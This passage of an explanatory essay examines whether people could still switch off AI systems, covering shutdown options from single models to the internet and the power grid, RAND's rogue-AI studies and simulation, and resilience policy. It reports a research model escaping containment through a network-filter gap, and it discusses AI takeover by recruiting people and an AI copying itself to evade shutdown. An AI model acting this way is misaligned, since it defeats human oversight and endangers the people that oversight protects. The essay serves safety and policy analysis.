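States that depend on oil income are a closer comparison, because their governments can raise money without taxing most of their people. Many are undemocratic. Norway has remained a democracy and saves much of its oil income in a public fund, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. Its example suggests that laws and ownership can protect people who have lost their economic importance, particularly if a country puts them in place before that loss.

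Critics also reply that if AI systems faithfully do what people want, people could ask them how to keep control, or own shares in the companies that run them. This would help, but good advice does not stop competitors from automating, and most people own few shares. If a small group of owners kept control of the machines, power would be concentrated rather than lost by all of humanity, but the majority would be in much the same position.

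Lee's view of automation is a stronger objection. If machines do 99 percent of a job but cannot finish it without a person, that person becomes harder to replace and can ask for more. If there were millions of such workers, people would keep real power over companies and governments, but if there were only a few thousand, those technicians might have enormous bargaining power while everyone else had almost none. Cotra and Lee also discuss the danger that, at that stage, an AI trying to take over would need to coerce or recruit only a small number of people.

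### The two dependences compared

| | People without electricity and computing | Computers without people |
|---|---|---|
| What fails first | Telephones and medical equipment within hours; food supplies last much longer | Most electricity and computing within days |
| Substitutes | Wells, firewood, animals and manual work, for some people | Robots for a limited but growing range of tasks |
| After a long interruption | Many have died, but survivors can have children and rebuild | Many chips would still work if someone restored the power |
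| How the dependence is changing | Growing where people scrap old equipment and lose skills | Falling for each machine; unclear for all machines together |

As of late 2026, almost all computers would stop working within a week if people disappeared, whereas some people would still be alive a year after losing electricity. People as a group also have better substitutes for machines than machines have for people, since hundreds of millions of people already live without electricity at home.

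An individual machine, however, can be restarted after a failure that would kill a person. A patient on a ventilator can die within hours of a power cut, and restoring the power will not revive them. A server that loses power may lose only its unfinished work. An AI system whose software and chips survived in a dry building could in principle be restarted years later if a person or a robot reconnected it.

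Robots' skills improved within months in 2026, while people's fallbacks change over years, as they retrain staff or let old equipment rust. People can strengthen their position by keeping manual methods in working order. There is no measure yet of how fast machines' dependence on people is falling. Cotra wants researchers to map every job that goes into producing and powering AI, estimate how many people those jobs still require, and repeat the count over time. A falling total would be much better evidence for premise 5 than any single robot demonstration.

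## Could people still switch the machines off?

According to the control argument, people could not switch the machines off, either because they would be physically unable to or because doing so would seriously harm them. Whether that is true depends on how much they would need to switch off.

| What people switch off | Who could do it | How fast | What people would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI model | The company that runs it | Seconds to hours | A research project or a product, usually with substitutes |
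| One company's models | The company, or a government with power over it | Hours to days | Services built on those models, until customers switch to a rival |
| All large AI systems | Nobody alone; mainly the American and Chinese governments together | Days, if they had already agreed how | Much office and software work, and any vital service with no fallback |
| The internet | Nobody alone | Hours to days, and never completely | Most electronic payments, orders and messages |
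| The power grid | The operators of each grid | Minutes for one grid | Phones within hours, then water, hospital care and food deliveries |

The times in the last three rows are judgements, because nobody has tried to do any of these things worldwide.

### One model or one company

OpenAI paused some of its own work twice in 2026. It announced the first pause in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. One reason was a security incident in July involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the level OpenAI calls critical. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company also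 moved resources to safety work.

TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes the second pause, which followed an escape on 20 September. A research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in a network filter and used it to contact an outside chatbot about a research question. The monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and nobody ended the run by hand until about two and a half hours later. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. It said it would resume only after checking its fixes and testing them against further attacks, and would replace the model involved with a fresh run.

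OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for each stage from training to release. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That is more than 250 times faster than in September, but it doesn't include any delay before someone gives the order.

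The pauses show that a leading company can stop its most advanced research while its rivals carry on. They caused relatively little disruption because they affected models in development, not products that customers relied on. Withdrawing a released model can be harder. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it for paying customers within days because so many users complained, some of them grieving for it as a companion. It retired the model from ChatGPT the following February.

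Governments can also make a company switch off its models, at least within their own borders. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks. Few people depended on it then, and the country carried on as usual.

A company cannot switch off a model that other people have downloaded. Meta could stop offering its Llama models, but the copies already on other people's computers would still work.

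### All large AI systems

Nobody has the authority to switch off every large AI system, but most of the hardware they run on is in two countries. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked, and China about 15 percent. If both governments agreed, they could shut most of it down. The buildings would be easy to find, because the largest use as much electricity as a city.

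Grid operators are gaining the means to disconnect large data centres. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires many new users of 75 megawatts or more to install equipment that lets the grid operator cut them off in an emergency. The law is meant to prevent blackouts, not to control AI. But a data centre that lost its grid supply would start its diesel generators, and one with its own gas plant might be barely affected. To stop the computers, officials would have to send people inside or get the owner to cooperate.

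Cutting the power to an AI's data centre would also stop everything else running there. A cloud company may run AI models in the same data centre as hospital records and card payments. Its engineers can stop the AI jobs and leave the others running, as long as they still control the software. Otherwise, they may have to either leave the AI on or cut the power and lose the hospital records too.

Smaller models would keep running on office servers and laptops, so AI computing would fall sharply but not stop.

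### Shutting down the internet

Switching off known data centres might not be enough if an AI had copied itself to computers around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the American research organisation RAND, considers what the United States could do in that case. It covers only methods that might work worldwide and that the country could carry out alone at short notice. It assumes an extreme case, in which the AI threatens people everywhere and can function without human maintenance.

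Vermeer describes three ways to shut down the internet:

- **Withdrawing the routes.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. Facebook did this to itself by accident in October 2021 and disappeared from the internet for about six hours. But Facebook controlled its own network, whereas the American government would need control of nearly all the largest networks, most of which are probably based abroad.
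- **Disabling the address book.** Computers use the domain name system to turn a website's name into a numerical address. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of this system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If all the root servers stopped, most lookups would probably fail after a day, as stored copies expired.
- **Disconnecting the cables.** There are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. The rest could still travel over private lines and satellites.

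The second method is the most practical for the United States, but it might do more harm to people than to the AI. People need names because they cannot remember long numerical addresses, whereas a capable AI could store the addresses and use them directly. After the first method, it might also find new routes through smaller networks that it controlled.

Even a successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies. People would still have to find and delete those copies, organising the search without the internet. Several countries have lived through weeks of national shutdowns, but the rest of the world was still online. Vermeer expects a worldwide shutdown without preparation to cause massive economic harm and significant harm to people's wellbeing.

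### Nuclear pulses and deliberate blackouts

Vermeer also considers exploding nuclear weapons high above the Earth to destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The pulse from one explosion would exceed three quarters of its maximum strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out to let the atmosphere recover.

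The pulses could also destroy the grid that people need to fight back, while leaving many AI chips intact. A windowless building with metal walls reduces the field inside to about a tenth, and large data centres may have similar protection. Long power lines pick up far more energy. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer concludes that a pulse may not be viable, and that cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would probably be better where officials know the target.

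Operators could black out their own grid within minutes, but this would harm people before it stopped the machines. Home ventilators and phone masts would fail within hours, while many data centres would run on diesel for a day or two. Officials would have to keep the power off for several days to stop most of the computing, and then restart the grid without outside power (a black start). Judging by real blackouts, a few days without power would probably kill only a small share of the population, even though this case best fits Kaczynski's claim that switching off the machines would amount to suicide.

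The last option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. One kind of program would spread across computers and use up their processing power, leaving less for the AI. Another would find and delete the AI's copies. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, but they are speculative, and people might lose control of them too.

These conclusions are gloomy partly because Vermeer chose the hardest case. The paper leaves out local measures and those that need long negotiations with other countries, though Vermeer says that planning with those countries before a crisis would provide better options. The paper also assumes that the AI can manage without human maintenance. As of late 2026, most computers could not run for a week without people. Workers could therefore stop an AI more slowly by refusing to refuel and repair its machines, but only if they knew which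 machines it was using.

### What officials struggled with

RAND has also tested how officials might make such decisions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former American officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. They played the senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president.

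In the first half, a cyberattack hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents carried out the attack without human direction. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories, and their goals are unknown.

The players struggled most with the question of who was behind the attack, because the possible answers called for incompatible responses. If China had done it, they wanted to prepare for a conflict over Taiwan, but if a rogue AI had done it, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They found some steps that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure.

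The players also did not know which equipment to unplug. They wanted to shut down only the most dangerous equipment but had no detailed list of vulnerable systems, so they used the government's general list of critical sectors. They thought the government was poorly able to shut down such equipment. It would need cooperation from the companies that make and run the equipment, some of them foreign. Some players suggested building physical switches into the machines, since an attacker who controlled the software could disable a software switch. Others worried about the effects on security and civil rights if so many products had a physical switch.

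The players had no plan to follow and no good estimate of the damage their own emergency measures would do. Smith and colleagues report that many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far.

The exercise cannot show how likely such an attack is, because RAND wrote the scenario and decided how far the AI would spread. It is better evidence that the American government was unprepared in 2025. Officials could prepare the missing lists, plans and agreements in advance.

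### Having the authority but not using it

Even officials with a list and a working switch might hesitate to use it. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines how people could lose control of an AI system in use, applying a method that safety engineers use to trace how accidents happen even when every part works as designed. In one scenario, the people in charge know they should take a system offline but are unwilling to do it.

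They give four reasons why people might not switch a system off. A company may rely on it for income, a vital service may be unable to run without it, powerful investors may resist any limits, or managers may have staked so much money and reputation on it that they cannot admit it has gone wrong. The return of GPT-4o suggests a fifth reason, that customers may be attached to the system.

Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about authority. An organisation may keep the legal right and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it increasingly hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. They say the test is whether people could reverse the arrangement in practice.

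A simple rule shows how this happens. Let p be the chance that a system is dangerous, H the harm it would do if left on, and L the harm from switching it off. If switching it off would prevent all of H, officials should do so when:

p × H > L

Suppose officials suspect that the AI running a city's waterworks is about to contaminate the supply, which would kill 100 people. If trained staff can take over and switching to manual control would kill one person, officials should act as soon as they think the chance of contamination is above 1 percent. If nobody can run the plant by hand and the shutdown would kill 50, they should wait until the chance is above 50 percent. Their legal powers are the same in both cases, but they need far stronger evidence to justify using them in the second. The players in RAND's exercise lacked good evidence.

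Waiting to switch a system off can also do harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that stopping a system does not undo what people and other programs have already done with its output. For example, turning off the waterworks' AI does not remove contaminated water from the pipes.

Neither paper measures how often people refuse to switch off a dangerous system. Both identify the risk by reasoning about how organisations work. This reasoning is plausible and fits the behaviour of Auckland's power company, which had no replacement ready and kept using cables it knew might fail.

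### How far AI has reached into vital services

The size of L depends on how much vital services already rely on AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is becoming essential in the United States to managing the power grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI also needs electricity, water and telecommunications, so a failure in either AI or these services could affect the other. They expect AI to replace workers gradually, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course.

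Utilities began connecting their equipment to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. Pendleton and colleagues base their warning partly on this history. They think the same pattern is repeating with higher stakes, because a failed AI control system at a utility could cut off power or water.

This is good evidence that dependence is growing, but "becoming essential" does not mean already essential. The IEA's survey suggests that many energy companies could still go back to their older methods. A utility that uses AI to predict which transformer will fail could return to regular inspections, but going back would be much harder for one that let AI run its pumps and dismissed its operators.

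Pendleton and colleagues spent a year studying the problem, drawing on established practice for introducing other risky technologies. They recommend that governments and companies apply such standards to AI in critical infrastructure now, before reversing course becomes prohibitively expensive. *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report from the OT Cyber Coalition based on four roundtables with nearly 70 participants, also calls for making operational resilience a central aim of American AI security policy. The coalition's members include companies that sell security products for industrial equipment, so they would benefit from some of the resulting spending.

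### Keeping the option open

Switching something off does less harm if people have prepared to live without it for a while. The same preparations help in an accidental blackout, so they are worth making even if no AI ever goes wrong.

Staff need to run the equipment by hand regularly, as well as keep a manual. In November 2018 the American defence research agency DARPA took utility crews to Plum Island, off Long Island, and had them restart a small isolated grid while a team of hackers attacked it. Drills like this show which instructions are out of date and how many people the work takes.

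A backup is of little use if it relies on the system that has failed. During Facebook's 2021 outage, the company's internal tools stopped working along with its public services, and engineers had trouble getting into the buildings to fix the fault. So a waterworks' manual controls should work without the AI, the internet or a login from a distant data centre.

**Local power grids.** A hospital or town with its own generators can disconnect from a failed grid and still have electricity. Princeton University did this after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, powering its campus from its own gas-fired plant. Local grids would also make it less dangerous to cut power to a region containing a rogue AI, as long as the data centres there did not have their own.

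Larger stocks of diesel, water treatment chemicals, medicines and spare transformers let officials leave a system off for longer before people come to harm.

In 2025 the European Commission urged households to keep enough essentials for at least 72 hours. Sweden's government advises keeping enough for a week. A family of four needs 84 litres of water for a week, at three litres per person per day. Households that can look after themselves leave more water and fuel for people who can't, but poorer families may need help to buy supplies or find room for them.

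These measures fit within the six priorities that the ITU and its partners set out in their report on digital failures:

1. Identify the critical risks, and map how a failure in one sector would affect others.
2. Treat accidental digital failures as a core risk in official planning.
3. Strengthen international standards, and cooperate on analogue fallbacks and joint planning exercises.
4. Coordinate early on the most acute threats.
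5. Help societies absorb digital failures and recover from them.
6. Build the trust and shared information that countries need to act together on early warnings.

The third and fifth priorities would do most to preserve people's ability to switch the machines off. The first would give officials something like the list that RAND's players wanted. But the priorities are so broad that a government could endorse all six without training any operators.

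### Who would pay

An obvious objection is that competitors will skip preparation to save money. A company that keeps extra staff and equipment pays for them every year, while one that doesn't may go decades without a disaster.

In another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) replies that preparation can be a competitive advantage. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of business, and argues that companies and countries should therefore aim for the largest net benefit, meaning AI's benefits minus the losses from accidents. Suppose one company gains 100 a year from AI and loses 30 to accidents. A more careful rival starts two years later and also gains 100 a year, but loses only 10. The rival catches up nine years after the first company started, then pulls ahead.

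The argument works best for frequent, moderate accidents whose costs fall on the company that caused them. It works less well for rare disasters, because a careless company may profit for years before one happens. It also fails when other people bear most of the harm. In a long outage, a water company that cannot run its pumps by hand loses some income, but its customers go without water. Competition alone will not correct this, so governments have to set rules or pay for some of the preparation.

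Finland funds its national emergency stores through a small charge on electricity and fuel. In the early 2020s the charge on electricity was 0.013 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, so a household using 5,000 kilowatt-hours a year paid 65 cents, before value added tax. Finnish law also requires drug manufacturers and importers to keep several months' supply of many important medicines. The charge is too small to explain much of why Finland's economy has grown more slowly than Sweden's since 2008.

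Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have paid much more to end their dependence on Russia's power grid. For decades they relied on Russia to keep their grids' frequency steady, which gave it a way to threaten their power supply. They spent years and about €1.6 billion, most of it from the European Union, building new lines and stabilising equipment. In February 2025 they disconnected from the Russian grid, ran on their own for about a day, and then joined the grid of continental Europe.

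Finland and the Baltic states prepared for war and blackmail by a neighbour, not for a rogue AI, but they show that countries will pay to keep alternatives available when they take a threat seriously. The Finnish charge applies to every electricity supplier in the country, so none can undercut the others by refusing to pay. AI companies compete across borders, and no comparable charge or rule yet applies to all of them.
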